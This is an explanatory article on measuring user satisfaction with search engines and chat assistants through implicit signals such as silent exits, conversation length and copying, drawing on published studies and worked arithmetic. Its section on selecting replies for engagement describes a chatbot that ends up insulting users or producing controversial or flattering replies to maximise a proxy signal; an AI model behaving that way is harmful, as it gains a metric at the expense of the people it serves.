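*Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2016) tested the rule that a user who searches the web on a phone and neither clicks nor rewords the search is satisfied. Users were satisfied with 32% of the 461 abandoned searches in the study, and with 45% of those that fit the rule. About 93% of the satisfying searches and 54% of the others fit the rule, so satisfying searches were about 1.7 times as likely to fit it. In a set of 3,489 searches judged by outside raters, applying the rule raised the satisfying share only from 45% to 49%.

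### Opposite conventions

Some companies and researchers nevertheless assign a fixed meaning to leaving, but they disagree about what it means. *TRACE*, the method for AI agents mentioned earlier, gives an abrupt ending and a thumbs-down the same weight, 1.0, and either is enough to send the conversation for diagnosis.

However, the same paper's instructions for the detecting program define abandonment as giving up in words, such as "Never mind" or "Forget it", and give it a weight of 0.5, too low to reach the threshold of 0.7 by itself. They also require a quotation as evidence, which someone who just closes the window doesn't provide. Whether the method flags a silent user therefore depends on which part of the paper a developer follows. The reported tests don't resolve this, because all 75 conversations are synthetic.

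Customer-service companies often make the opposite assumption. Intercom charges businesses $0.99 for each issue its bot, Fin, resolves. According to Fin's pricing page, an "assumed resolution" occurs when the customer gets an answer, doesn't ask for further help and stays away for 24 hours. The page confirms that this includes a frustrated customer who just leaves, so the business pays unless the software detects the frustration and passes the customer to a human.

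Intercom cancels the charge for a resolution if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. It also doesn't count silence as a resolution if the bot's last message was a clarifying question. The second rule is sensible, since a question can't have solved the problem, but it rewards the bot for guessing instead of asking, because silence after a guess still counts as a success.

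Intercom can count a conversation as resolved, and charge for it, even when the customer has asked for a person. According to Sher's help page, *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, this happens when the customer is asked for some information first, under an optional setting, and then stops replying.

Zendesk waits for 72 hours of inactivity and, if the customer gave no feedback, has an AI program check whether the bot's reply was relevant. The check should catch replies that answer the wrong question, but a relevant reply can still be incorrect, or be correct and not help the customer.

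In the table above, treating every silent exit as a success would be correct for 86% of the 840 silent users, while treating every one as a failure would be correct for only 14%. However, the first rule would misclassify 120 of the 200 dissatisfied users. The silent-exit rate also understates changes in satisfaction. If the share of satisfied users fell from 80% to 60%, the share of all users who leave silently would fall only from 84% to 78%.

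### Purchase advice with no recorded outcome

People's actions after a chat may show how useful the answer was, but chat logs seldom record them. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examines 67 episodes for such evidence. In each, someone asked an AI assistant for help with a purchase, most often accommodation. In 52 episodes, the assistant offered options or named places to buy.

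In 49 of the 67 episodes, the user wrote nothing more about the purchase. In the other 18, users sent 47 follow-up messages, mostly asking for more options, prices or practical details. One user rejected the suggested accommodation because of its cost and distance. Nobody reported a purchase, committed to one or abandoned the idea, so the outcome is unknown in all 67 episodes.

Five of the 49 users left the request but stayed in the chat and wrote about something else. Counting every later message as a reaction to the advice would give 23 reactions instead of 18, 28% too many. Looking for silent exits only at the end of a conversation would miss these five users.

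Many of the missing outcomes presumably exist outside the log. Tannenbaum cites a survey in which 57.5% of US adults who use AI at least occasionally said they had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation, and the same share said they had decided against a purchase because of one. These figures cover each person's whole history with chatbots, so they don't show how often a single conversation leads to a purchase.

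The study is small, and Tannenbaum works for Aiso, which helps brands become more visible in AI answers. The episodes come from the company's own database, and a single AI assistant chose and labeled them without a human check. Some records may also stop before the real conversation did, in which case the user hadn't gone silent.

Researchers can record how every conversation ends by simulating the users. *UXBench Pro* (2026) uses a program as the user and sorts its exits into satisfied ones and abandonments. Claude Opus 4.8 had the most of both, with 152 satisfied exits and 47 abandonments. Across the assistants tested, the rate of resolved conversations was almost unrelated to the rate of abandoned ones (r = 0.106). *RealWorldShop* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measures how often customers played by a language model leave a shopping assistant early. Such tests may be useful for comparing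 assistants, but they aren't evidence about how often real people give up, because a simulated user leaves when its instructions and training lead it to.

### Touch and reading behavior

Williams and colleagues tried to tell good abandonment from bad by what people did on their phones before leaving. They gave 60 participants five tasks that a results page might answer directly, such as converting units or finding a sports score. After each task, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted ratings of 4 and 5 as satisfied.

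Participants rated whole tasks, which averaged 2.2 searches each, but the researchers needed a label for every search. They assumed that the last search of a satisfying task had satisfied the user and that all the others had not. They took a larger set of searches from the logs of a digital assistant and showed outside raters a screenshot of each search's results, along with the searches before and after it. The raters agreed only moderately (kappa 0.46).

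A phone doesn't record where its owner is looking, so the researchers estimated reading time from what was on the screen:

reading time of an answer = sum over all views of (seconds the view lasted × share of the screen the answer filled).

An answer that fills half the screen for 10 seconds and a quarter of it for 4 seconds gets 5 + 1 = 6 seconds.

Total time on the results page was not significantly related to satisfaction. In the user study, satisfaction tended to be higher when people spent longer reading relative to the size of the first answer (correlation 0.10) and lower when they swiped more (−0.08). The strongest on-screen signal was how much of the ordinary search results people had brought into view, which correlated negatively with satisfaction (−0.29), presumably because those who scrolled through them were still looking.

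The best program in the study combined these measures with facts about the search, such as its length and whether the user reworded it afterwards. The table compares it with the model that Hwang and colleagues built ten years later. (The kappas are calculated from the published results.)

| Abandoned searches | Who judged satisfaction or success | Share judged good | Accuracy of always guessing the commoner label | Accuracy of the best program | Kappa |
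|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, 461 from the user study | Users | 32% | 68% | 75% | 0.48 |
| Williams and colleagues, 3,489 from logs | Outside raters | 45% | 55% | 68% | 0.36 |
| Hwang and colleagues, 1,895 from logs | Outside raters | 53% | 53% | 68% | 0.36 |

The 75% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. When the program classified a search as satisfying, it was right only 59% of the time, though that is nearly twice the base rate. The labels also made the task easier, because the researchers counted any search followed by another in the same task as dissatisfying, and the program's input included whether the user had reworded the search. Using screen behavior alone, which mostly avoids this circularity, gave an accuracy of 70% and a kappa of about 0.37.

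Adding information about which kinds of answer appeared on the page, such as a weather box, raised the accuracy to 78%. The researchers left this information out of their main model because including it would let a search engine improve its score just by showing more weather boxes.

*Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements* (2021) uses mouse movements instead of touch, and *Context-Aware Web Search Abandonment Prediction* (2014) takes the user's earlier abandoned searches into account. Hwang and colleagues' model treats an abandoned search as successful if the user spent a meaningful amount of time on the page, didn't scroll down immediately or very far, and didn't reword the search in a way that suggested a struggle. An older rule for abandoned searches was right only 45% of the time on the same data, slightly worse than chance.

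Microsoft uses the new model to compare versions of its search engine, where many errors on single searches should cancel out. In one experiment, clicks improved but estimated good abandonment fell, so the team investigated further and didn't release the change at once. The researchers also examined 12 experiments that had significantly changed the number of sessions per user. The new measure moved significantly in the same direction in seven, in the opposite direction in one, and not significantly in four. That is decent agreement, although people can return often to a search engine they find only tolerable.

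Neither method transfers easily to chat. The most useful on-screen signal was scrolling through the results around the answer, which a chat window doesn't have. Microsoft also doesn't use its measure when a new design changes the page information the measure relies on, because a design can change scrolling without changing satisfaction. Chat has a similar problem because long answers make people scroll more.

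### Four labels for a request

*Predicting User Engagement Status for Online Evaluation of Intelligent Assistants* (Meng, Yue and Glass, 2020) sorts requests by whether the system responded correctly and whether the user continued with the request.

| | User goes on with the request | User stops |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response | Continuation | Fulfillment |
| Wrong response | Reformulation | Abandonment |

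In one example, a caller asks a restaurant service for a postcode and gets a general description of the restaurant. The caller asks again, gets the same description and says "Thank you good bye". The first request leads to a reformulation and the second to abandonment, despite the thanks.

Outside raters applied the labels to 4,000 conversations from four systems and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.79. Abandonment ranged from 2.5% of requests on a restaurant service to 11.4% on Google Home.

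Fulfilled and abandoned requests end the same way, so raters choose between the two labels by judging the response. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that they can recognize an unhappy user by the way the user leaves. Judging the response is easy when someone wanted a postcode and didn't get one, but it was much harder for the raters of the Chinese search conversations.

The researchers also trained programs to assign the labels. Given only the user's request, one program scored 0.42 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Adding the system's response raised the score to 0.58, and adding the user's next message raised it to 0.67. A user who leaves silently doesn't send that next message. Abandoned requests made up only about a ninth of all requests on Google Home, but 21 of the 50 errors the researchers inspected there.

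### The last messages

When a user leaves without comment, an analyst can still look at what happened just before. If the user didn't answer the assistant's last question, something was clearly left unfinished, which Intercom's billing rule takes into account. A user who had already rewritten the request twice is also less likely to be satisfied than one who asked once. If only half of the users who rewrite twice are satisfied with the third answer, then under the earlier assumptions 60% of those who leave silently are satisfied, and counting them all as successes would be wrong in 40% of cases.

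The user's last message is a reaction to the second-to-last answer. Someone who complains, gets another answer and leaves may have left because the last answer worked. To find out, the analyst has to judge whether that answer fixed the problem the user complained about. This is possible if the complaint was about a missing column in a table, but much harder if it was "this sounds wrong".

Many conversations contain no reaction before the user leaves, because the user's only message is the original request, written before seeing any answer. This was true of about a third of the Google developers' conversations and 44 of Tannenbaum's 67.

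### Returning with the same question

Some people who give up try again later, which can show that they did not leave satisfied the first time. In *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*, Osmundsen (2026) asked Intercom to count customers who open a new conversation within a chosen period after an assumed resolution, as well as those who reopen the old one. Intercom marked the request as released the following month.

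Customers can also come back by email or phone. evidueMaker (2026) asked about this on Intercom's user forum, in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, while considering a product to measure it. Nobody who replied had a figure for how often it happens. One participant, whose company has about 2,000 conversations a month, had found only a handful that Intercom counted as resolved while the customer was still struggling. The participant thought that in most of these the bot had given a good answer that the customer didn't follow or didn't like. Even if the answers were good, these customers were dissatisfied.

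Another participant recommends matching customers across systems by email address or phone number and flagging anyone who makes contact within 72 hours of a resolution, then repeating the check with a seven-day window. Someone then has to read a sample of the flagged contacts, because some of these customers will have a new problem. The longer window catches more late returns, but also more unrelated ones.

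A third participant points out that a customer may leave happy because the bot has promised a refund, whether or not the refund went through. The satisfaction is real at that moment but may disappear a week later. Comparing the promise with the billing records would reveal a missing refund sooner than waiting for the customer to complain.

Asking the same question again later is stronger evidence of dissatisfaction than not asking again is of satisfaction. If 30% of the dissatisfied and 3% of the satisfied among the table's 840 silent users returned to ask again, 36 dissatisfied and about 22 satisfied users would return. A return would therefore raise the probability of dissatisfaction from 14% to 63%, while the probability among those who didn't return would fall only to 11%. Most users who gave up would not return, and they may have used another chatbot, asked a colleague or dropped the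 matter.

Checking whether users of a general chat assistant return with the same question requires user accounts, stored conversations and a program that can recognize the question in different words. It also has to account for people who ask again because they forgot a good answer. A return with a different question is even weaker evidence about satisfaction. In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that an apology from ChatGPT was the best predictor of a student's return the next week.

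### Asking people as they leave

The most direct way to distinguish satisfied users from those who gave up is to ask them why they left. *Leaving So Soon?* (2012) collected people's reasons for abandoning web searches, both as they left and in a later survey. Satisfaction was a common reason, but one in five cases had nothing to do with satisfaction. An exit question with only "helpful" and "not helpful" as answers would misclassify these people. The question should also let users say that they were interrupted and, ideally, whether they plan to try elsewhere.

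A company that asks users who left whether they were satisfied should choose those users at random. Volunteers differ from other users, and a rule such as asking after long conversations would also select unusual cases. Even with random selection, people still decide whether to answer. Suppose a company asks 1,000 users who left silently, and 200 reply, of whom 170 (85%) were satisfied. The true share of satisfied users among the 1,000 could be anywhere from 17%, if none of the other 800 were satisfied, to 97%, if all of them were.

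The company could narrow this range by pursuing a random 100 of the 800 who didn't reply, for example with a small payment. Say 90 of them now answer and 63 are satisfied. Depending on the last 10, between 63% and 73% of this sample was satisfied. Applied to all 800, this puts the share among the original 1,000 between 67% and 75%, plus or minus sampling error. The 85% from the first round was too high. (Payment may make people more generous, so the new range could be somewhat too high as well.)

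The question is hard to time because the software can't detect when a user is about to leave. One option is to show the question under randomly chosen answers and later select the answers after which the user left, but many people will reply before they have tried the formula or cooked the recipe. Another is to ask a day later. By then users know whether the answer worked, but they may have forgotten the conversation, and the software can reach only those who allow notifications or gave an email address.

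The question might also change what users do, for instance by reminding them to ask for a correction. Because the answers that had the question were chosen at random, the company can measure this effect by comparing how often users leave after answers with and without it.

If the company asks the same question of users who write a parting message and users who leave silently, it can estimate what share of satisfied users and what share of dissatisfied users leave silently. The earlier arithmetic used invented values for these two shares, and nobody seems to have published real ones for a general chat assistant. The company would have to estimate them again after a redesign, because a new button or a more talkative assistant could change how people leave.

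## Conversation length

Companies can measure the length of every chat, and no other signal has such wide coverage, but length has no fixed relation to satisfaction. A user whose spreadsheet formula keeps failing will send more messages than one whose formula works at once. People who talk to a fictional character for fun will probably send more messages the more they enjoy it. A student who asks five more questions about photosynthesis may be interested in the subject or confused by the explanation.

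A long conversation can be a good one, even at work. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 249,834 conversations with Claude. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for tasks without lasting consequences and 12.4 for high-stakes tasks, such as contracts. About half the conversations contained friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer. When users corrected the problem directly, the friction led to clarification, a better result or learning in 62% of cases. These figures are rough, because a language model assigned the labels and the researchers checked each type of label on only ten conversations.

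The assistant taught the user something in 67% of the conversations that Shao and colleagues assessed for teaching. They worked from logs, so they couldn't ask users whether the longer lessons were better.

### Turns, minutes and words

Length can mean the number of turns (a user's message and the answer to it), the time spent, or the number of words in the user's messages. These measures can give very different results. In *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026), a very small study of people using a language model for complex tasks, one participant sent a single long prompt about a 30-day trip and spent 71 minutes on the task. Another took 12 turns, five of them to correct the model. The study also tested a tool that helps people write a prompt by asking them questions. With the tool, every participant needed only one turn with the language model, but that count excludes the work of answering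 the tool's questions.

The number of turns and the total time can even change in opposite directions. When Irvine and colleagues artificially delayed their entertainment chatbot's replies, conversations had 3% fewer messages with a one-second delay and 6% fewer with a two-second delay. Each remaining exchange took longer, so the total time may well have gone up.

The assistant's wordiness also complicates the use of conversation length as a measure of satisfaction. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) compared language models handling simulated customer complaints. Llama 3.3 70B had some of the longest conversations but the shortest answers, while GPT-4o gave the longest answers in fairly short conversations. More turns or longer answers did not necessarily mean more progress with the complaint.

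Averages can also mislead, because a few very long conversations raise them. Yu, Cohn and colleagues (2019), in *Gunrock*, analyzed 34,432 conversations with a chatbot for casual talk. The mean length was 20.9 turns and 7.3 minutes, but the median was only 13 turns and 2.9 minutes.

Yu and colleagues also tested the length of users' messages. Users rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 stars, and each additional word per message was associated with a rating 0.01 stars higher. The relationship is statistically clear but tiny, since ten more words per message corresponds to only a tenth of a star. They acknowledge that talkative people may enjoy talking to a chatbot more.

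### Coding and other tasks

Among the Google developers, conversations with negative sentiment lasted about 10 turns, positive ones about 6 and neutral ones about 4. Nam and colleagues suggest that length could help identify developers who are struggling. But the sentiment labels come from the tone of the developers' messages, not from ratings.

Part of the difference would arise even if length had nothing to do with satisfaction, because a longer conversation gives people more chances to write something negative. About 8.4% of follow-up messages in this dataset were negative. If every follow-up message had an 8.4% chance of being negative, 23% of four-turn conversations and 55% of ten-turn conversations would contain at least one.

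Longer conversations also give people more chances to write something positive, so the gap between negative and positive conversations is better evidence than the gap between negative and neutral ones. But conversation length still affects this comparison, because the researchers averaged the scores within each conversation, and negative messages were about seven times as common as positive ones. A long conversation with one thank-you will often contain a complaint or two, which makes its average score neutral or negative.

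*Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) also reports that satisfaction falls as programming chats get longer. The chats come from the public collections WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and a language model estimated satisfaction on a five-point scale. Bug fixing made up 11.5% to 15.1% of the tasks in conversations of two to four turns, about 26% at five turns and 71% at fourteen. (The last figure is five in seven, so it may describe very few conversations.)

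The paper attributes the lower scores of long conversations to poor first answers that need repeated repairs. That surely happens, but the kind of task could produce the same pattern. Debugging a configuration had the lowest average score of any task, 2.69, and questions about databases had the highest, 3.99. If debugging takes more turns than asking about a database, long conversations will score lower even if the extra turns help.

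In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), ratings of the coach's answers averaged 4.36 in the first five turns and 4.12 from the fifteenth turn on. Only users who were still in the conversation could rate the late answers, so if dissatisfied users tended to leave early, the decline would have been larger had everyone stayed. The late answers may also have been worse, since the coach used its software tools in only 26% of late turns, compared with 70% at the peak.

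### How a mixture of tasks can reverse the result

Suppose a company has 1,000 conversations, half of them about quick questions and half about debugging. It counts a conversation of ten or more turns as long and asks every user whether they were satisfied. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Task | Short conversations | Satisfied | Long conversations | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick questions | 450 | 360 (80%) | 50 | 45 (90%) |
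| Debugging | 100 | 40 (40%) | 400 | 200 (50%) |
| All | 550 | 400 (73%) | 450 | 245 (54%) |

Within each of the two kinds of task, users with long conversations are satisfied ten percentage points more often than users with short ones, but when the data are combined, they are satisfied 18 points less often. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It occurs because most long conversations are about debugging, which is hard and leaves many people unhappy however long they spend on it.

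A fairer comparison than the one in the bottom row gives both tasks the same weight in each group. The satisfied share is then (80% + 40%) / 2 = 60% for short conversations and (90% + 50%) / 2 = 70% for long ones. An analyst who saw only the bottom row might tell the company to shorten conversations, which could be a mistake.

This adjustment requires a sufficiently specific label for every task. "Debugging" covers both a missing bracket and a fault that appears once a week, so the same reversal could occur within the debugging row. The adjusted figure also does not show that extra turns cause satisfaction. People may keep going because they can already see that the assistant is making progress, and give up otherwise.

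Differences between users can have the same effect as differences between tasks. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. People who used it on more days sent more messages per conversation and also appeared to complete more of their tasks. An analyst who pooled all users could conclude that longer conversations are more successful, although the link may come entirely from who was chatting. (The completion labels are weak. Two people who labeled the same conversations reached a kappa of only 0.25, and the labels partly reflect whether the user had a concrete task at all.)

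Average conversation length can also change because the mix of users changes. The average number of user messages per Copilot conversation rose about 1.5-fold in six months, but individual users changed their habits very little. Hicke and Tomlinson attribute the rise mainly to new users who behaved differently from the earlier ones. A company that took the rise as a sign of growing enthusiasm or growing trouble would be misreading a change in its mix of users.

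Researchers can avoid these problems by controlling conversation length in an experiment. *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?* (2024) describes a user study of two GPT-4-based chatbots whose conversation length the researchers could vary. Participants asked the chatbots some questions that invite discussion and some that don't. Separating the two makes sense because people probably welcome extra turns more in a discussion than when they want a simple fact.

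### Social chatbots

The largest body of evidence on casual conversation comes from the Alexa Prize, a former Amazon competition whose entrants included Chirpy Cardinal and Gunrock. Alexa customers chatted with a university team's bot and could then rate, from 1 to 5, how they felt about talking to it again. The organizers treated length and rating as separate measures. According to *Athena 2.0* (2021), which describes another entry, the grand prize required both conversations of at least 20 minutes and an average rating of 4.0.

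For single conversations, length and rating were only weakly related. Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon (2018), in *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation*, report a correlation of 0.11 for their bot in the 2017 competition. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020), a thesis about a different bot, reports 0.15 for 41,076 conversations. Even at 0.15, the number of turns accounts for about 2% of the variation in ratings.

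The relationship looks much stronger between bots. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2018) reports a correlation of 0.81 between median conversation time and user ratings among the bots that took part in 2017. If the figure covers all sixteen teams, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.9, so the correlation is probably strong but its size is uncertain.

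These results are compatible, because averaging over thousands of conversations removes most of the noise in single ones, such as a user leaving for dinner or rating generously, and leaves mainly the difference between the bots. A bot that keeps misunderstanding people will have short conversations and poor ratings. Length was therefore a reasonable way to rank these bots, but a very poor way to tell whether a particular user had enjoyed the chat.

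Very short and very long conversations are especially hard to interpret. *Athena 2.0* mentions that many conversations of one or two turns came from people who had started the bot by accident. Shalyminov and colleagues found that some extremely long conversations consisted of users repeating themselves. They dropped the longest 5% and everything under three turns before training their model. Venkatesh and colleagues considered that misunderstandings might lengthen conversations, but judged from a random sample that the effect was negligible.

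Length also distorts other signals, because longer conversations contain more of nearly everything. In Shalyminov and colleagues' data, the number of turns correlated at 0.67 with the number of compliments and at 0.49 with the number of complaints. Raw counts can therefore hide a sign of dissatisfaction. In the thesis, the number of times a user turned down a topic correlated slightly positively with the rating (0.03), while the share of the user's turns that turned down a topic correlated negatively (−0.10). Analysts who count complaints or rejections should divide by the number of turns.

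Despite the weak correlation, Shalyminov and colleagues got useful results from length. They trained one model to recognize replies from long conversations and another to recognize replies from highly rated ones. They then tested how often each model picked a reply that a user had praised over one drawn at random from the whole dataset. With 500,000 training examples each, the length model was right 82% of the time and the rating model 85%. Because unrated conversations also have a length, the researchers could train the length model on more data, which raised its accuracy to 87%.

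This test is fairly easy because a random reply usually has nothing to do with what the user just said. It shows that a length model can learn to avoid irrelevant replies, but not that it can distinguish a satisfying reply from one that merely keeps the user talking.

Newer evidence on emotional conversations is more limited. *AttuneBench* (2026) found that length was roughly unrelated to model quality. But participants had to tag their moods, write an ideal reply and compare several alternatives after every turn, so only 38 of the 200 conversations went beyond six turns, and length mostly reflected people's patience with the task.

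### Choosing replies that keep people talking

The experiments at Chai Research, the company behind the Chai app, are also dated, since they used GPT-J, a model far weaker than current ones. They are still informative because the company changed how the chatbot chose its replies and then measured both conversation length and retention. The ranking by length differs from the ranking by retention, which was discussed earlier with the retry button.

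| What the model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't retry the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three versions, the one that chose replies to keep the conversation going lengthened conversations the most but brought back the fewest additional users. The version that chose replies users wouldn't retry hardly changed conversation length but had twice the effect on retention. Choosing between the versions by conversation length would therefore have meant picking the worst one for retention.

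Irvine and colleagues also tried choosing replies by their predicted star rating. A model that predicted whether a reply would get at least three of four stars lengthened conversations by about 10%, while one that predicted whether it would get all four lengthened them by about 1%, which is within the margin of error. Avoiding bad replies thus seems to have lengthened conversations more than seeking the best ones.

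Unlike these experiments, *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) examined what the selected replies were like. The researchers used 3.1 million replies that Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had given to members of the public. They trained a small model to predict a signal in the user's next message, such as whether it would have at least 20 words. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the small model picked the one it rated most likely to produce the signal.

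Five outside raters compared each selected reply with one from the original BlenderBot, and the majority decided which was better. The table shows how much more often they preferred the selected reply than the original, in percentage points. GPT-3.5 judged whether each reply was controversial or unfriendly, and it agreed with the researchers more than 90% of the time.

| Signal used to select replies | Lead over the original | Controversial | Unfriendly |
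|---|---|---|---|
| None (original BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user replies at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The next message has at least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| The next message has at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The next message is joyful and has at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The 12-point gain came from selecting for long messages, not long conversations. Raters preferred the replies selected this way in 43% of comparisons and the originals in 31%, with the rest tied. Selecting for whether the user replies at all, the signal closest to conversation length, brought no gain and produced the most controversial replies. Pang and colleagues also tried to predict how many more messages a user would send, but they dropped that signal because their best model was right only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

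Selecting for joyful messages produced nearly as large a gain and halved the share of controversial replies. When the researchers excluded off-topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere replies, the lead grew to about 16 points for long messages and 17 for joyful ones.

The shares of controversial and unfriendly replies appear to come from 200 replies per method. If so, the rise in unfriendly replies from 9.0% to 12.5% is a difference of seven replies and could well be due to chance. The fall in controversial replies from 17.0% to 8.5% is less likely to be due to chance. The leads are probably a little too high, because the researchers collected 100 comparisons for each signal and then another 100 only for the signals that had done well.

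Choosing among 20 candidates may also help regardless of the signal used. A version of BlenderBot that picked its most probable candidate led the original by 3 points. In direct comparisons with that version, selecting for long messages led by 7.5 points and selecting for joy led by 4.

The raters judged single replies from other people's conversations, and their instructions defined a good reply as sensible, engaging and friendly. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether BlenderBot's users would have been more satisfied with the new replies. It does show that selecting replies to elicit user messages of at least five words favored replies that sought information, for example by asking a question, which is an easy way to get someone to write more. BlenderBot sought information in 32.5% of its original replies and 56% of the selected ones.

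### Why a valid signal can fail once a chatbot is optimized for it

A signal can correlate with users' ratings in a log because most of its causes are good. If a company then selects replies that increase the signal, it also selects for the rare bad causes, which can become common.

Suppose 60% of a chatbot's replies are interesting, 38% are dull and 2% are insulting. Users write a long message after 50% of the interesting replies, 20% of the dull ones and 80% of the insulting ones, because people who feel insulted tend to argue back. In 1,000 logged replies, 392 get a long message, and 300 of these (77%) are interesting. Only 60% of all replies are interesting, so a long message is a decent signal that a reply was interesting.

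Now the chatbot writes 20 candidates each time and picks the one most likely to get a long message. If any of the 20 is insulting, which has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰), it picks an insulting one. Otherwise it picks an interesting one, since at least one is nearly always available.

| | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Interesting replies | 60% | 67% |
| Dull replies | 38% | almost 0% |
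| Insulting replies | 2% | 33% |
| Replies that get a long message | 39% | 60% |

The signal has improved by half and the share of interesting replies has risen, but the chatbot now insults people in a third of its replies. The prediction model made no mistakes in this example, so a more accurate one wouldn't help. More data from the old log wouldn't help much either, because insults were so rare there that they had almost no effect on the agreement between long messages and ratings.

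A company can detect the problem by collecting new ratings after the change and reading a sample of the replies. It can also select for a signal that insults don't produce. This is presumably why joy worked better than length alone in the BlenderBot experiment. But selecting for joy can also reward flattery, and Pang and colleagues warn that a chatbot that avoids controversial replies may also avoid serious subjects that users want to discuss, such as social injustice.

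## Copying, accepting and reading answers

Copying is a more specific signal than conversation length because it points to one answer, and often one paragraph of it. A user who copies a cover letter has probably decided it is good enough to send, or at least to edit. Users also copy for their own purposes, so the signal doesn't depend on their willingness to give feedback.

People also copy bad answers. They paste a doubtful claim into a search engine to check it, or quote a sentence back to the assistant to complain about it. Programmers usually have to copy code to test it. If it fails, they may paste the error message into the chat, but an analyst who counts only copies will still record a success.

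Many good answers need no copying. Someone who asks whether cooked rice can go in the freezer only has to read the reply, and a coding agent that edits the user's files directly leaves nothing to copy. Logs also miss some copies. A log of clicks on the copy button doesn't include keyboard shortcuts, and logging those too would still miss users who copy part of an answer by hand.

No public study seems to have compared copies in a chat assistant with the same users' ratings of the answers. The nearest large comparison comes from Stack Overflow (2021), a website where programmers answer one another's questions. It logged every copy on its pages for two weeks, about 40.6 million. Accepted answers, which the asker has marked as the solution, averaged 6.5 copies, compared with 4.8 for other answers. These averages appear to leave out answers that nobody copied, so the real gap may be larger. Answers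 with more votes also had more copies, though visitors tend to see them first.

Still, 52% of the copies from answers came from answers without the mark. The most copied answer with a negative score had 288 copies. It was a shorter version of an accepted answer on the same page, which had 493. Visitors also copied from questions, probably to reproduce the problem described there. (The first version of the logging software recorded hundreds of copies when someone held the keys down, so it is safer to count whether a user copied from an answer than how many copies the log contains.)

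### What a missing copy means

In the model of copying by Wang and colleagues, a copy requires that the user both likes the answer and takes the trouble to act. Suppose users like 70% of answers and copy 30% of those they like. For 1,000 answers, this gives:

| | Liked | Disliked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 210 | 0 | 210 |
| Not copied | 490 | 300 | 790 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

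Users liked 490 of the 790 uncopied answers (62%), so a company that treated every uncopied answer as bad would be wrong about most of them. As a flag for dissatisfaction, a missing copy has 100% recall but only 38% precision, not much above the 30% base rate.

The zero in the table is unrealistic, since people do copy answers they dislike. If they copy 5% of them, the log contains 15 more copies. Users then liked 210 of the 225 copied answers, so there is still a 93% chance that a user liked an answer they copied. The share of uncopied answers that users liked hardly changes, at 490 of 775, or 63%.

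By Bayes' rule, a copy in this example multiplies the odds that the user liked the answer by 0.30/0.05, or 6, while a missing copy multiplies them by 0.70/0.95, or 0.74. A copy is therefore much stronger evidence than its absence. Its strength depends on the 5% copy rate for disliked answers, which is an invented figure. If users copy 15% of the answers they dislike, the probability that they liked a copied answer falls from 93% to 82%. Programmers who test every piece of code they get might copy good and bad answers equally often, in which case a copy would not be evidence of satisfaction.

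### Correcting for missing copies

The chance that users copy an answer they like also varies with the request. As Wang and colleagues point out, people often copy a useful answer to a factual question into a document, but seldom copy a line of casual chat. Their method therefore estimates two probabilities for each request and answer: p, the chance that the user likes the answer, and t, the chance that the user acts. Together they define four groups, of which only the first produces copies:

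- liked and active, with probability p × t
- liked and passive, with probability p × (1 − t)
- disliked and active, with probability (1 − p) × t
- disliked and passive, with probability (1 − p) × (1 − t)

"Active" has an odd meaning in the third group, because these users do nothing that a log could record. They would have copied the answer if they had liked it. An uncopied answer belongs to one of the last three groups, so

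chance that the user liked an uncopied answer = p × (1 − t) / (1 − p × t).

With p = 0.7 and t = 0.3, this is 0.49/0.79, the 62% found above. If users copy 80% of the factual answers they like, the chance that they liked an uncopied one falls to 32%, so a missing copy is a fairly bad sign. If they copy only 5% of the casual replies they like, the chance is 69%, almost the same as the 70% for all replies.

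The method uses these chances as partial labels. A copied answer counts as fully liked, while an uncopied answer with a 62% chance of being liked counts as 0.62 of a liked answer and 0.38 of a disliked one. For the table above, this gives 210 + 790 × 0.62, or about 700 liked answers, which is the correct number. A language model converts each request and answer into a list of numbers, and two small neural networks estimate p and t from that list. The program calculates the partial labels from these estimates, trains both networks on them, and repeats these steps with the new estimates.

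Wang and colleagues prove that training on the partial labels is unbiased, meaning that on average it is equivalent to training on users' true opinions. But the proof assumes that the probabilities of the four groups are already correct, which can't be confirmed from copying data alone because those data determine only the product p × t. In the example, users copy 21% of answers, but they would also copy 21% if they liked only 30% of answers and copied 70% of those. They would then have liked 11% of the uncopied answers rather than 62%. The equations for p and t are symmetric, so swapping their values would fit the data equally well, however many copies were recorded. Explicit ratings of a random sample of uncopied answers would show which values are correct.

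The method also assumes that, for a given request and answer, users who like the answer are no more likely to be active than users who don't. This sounds doubtful but does little harm, because the model also assumes that users never copy an answer they dislike, so only the copying rate among those who like it affects the result. This second assumption is more important, and Wang and colleagues leave accidental clicks and other misleading copies to future work.

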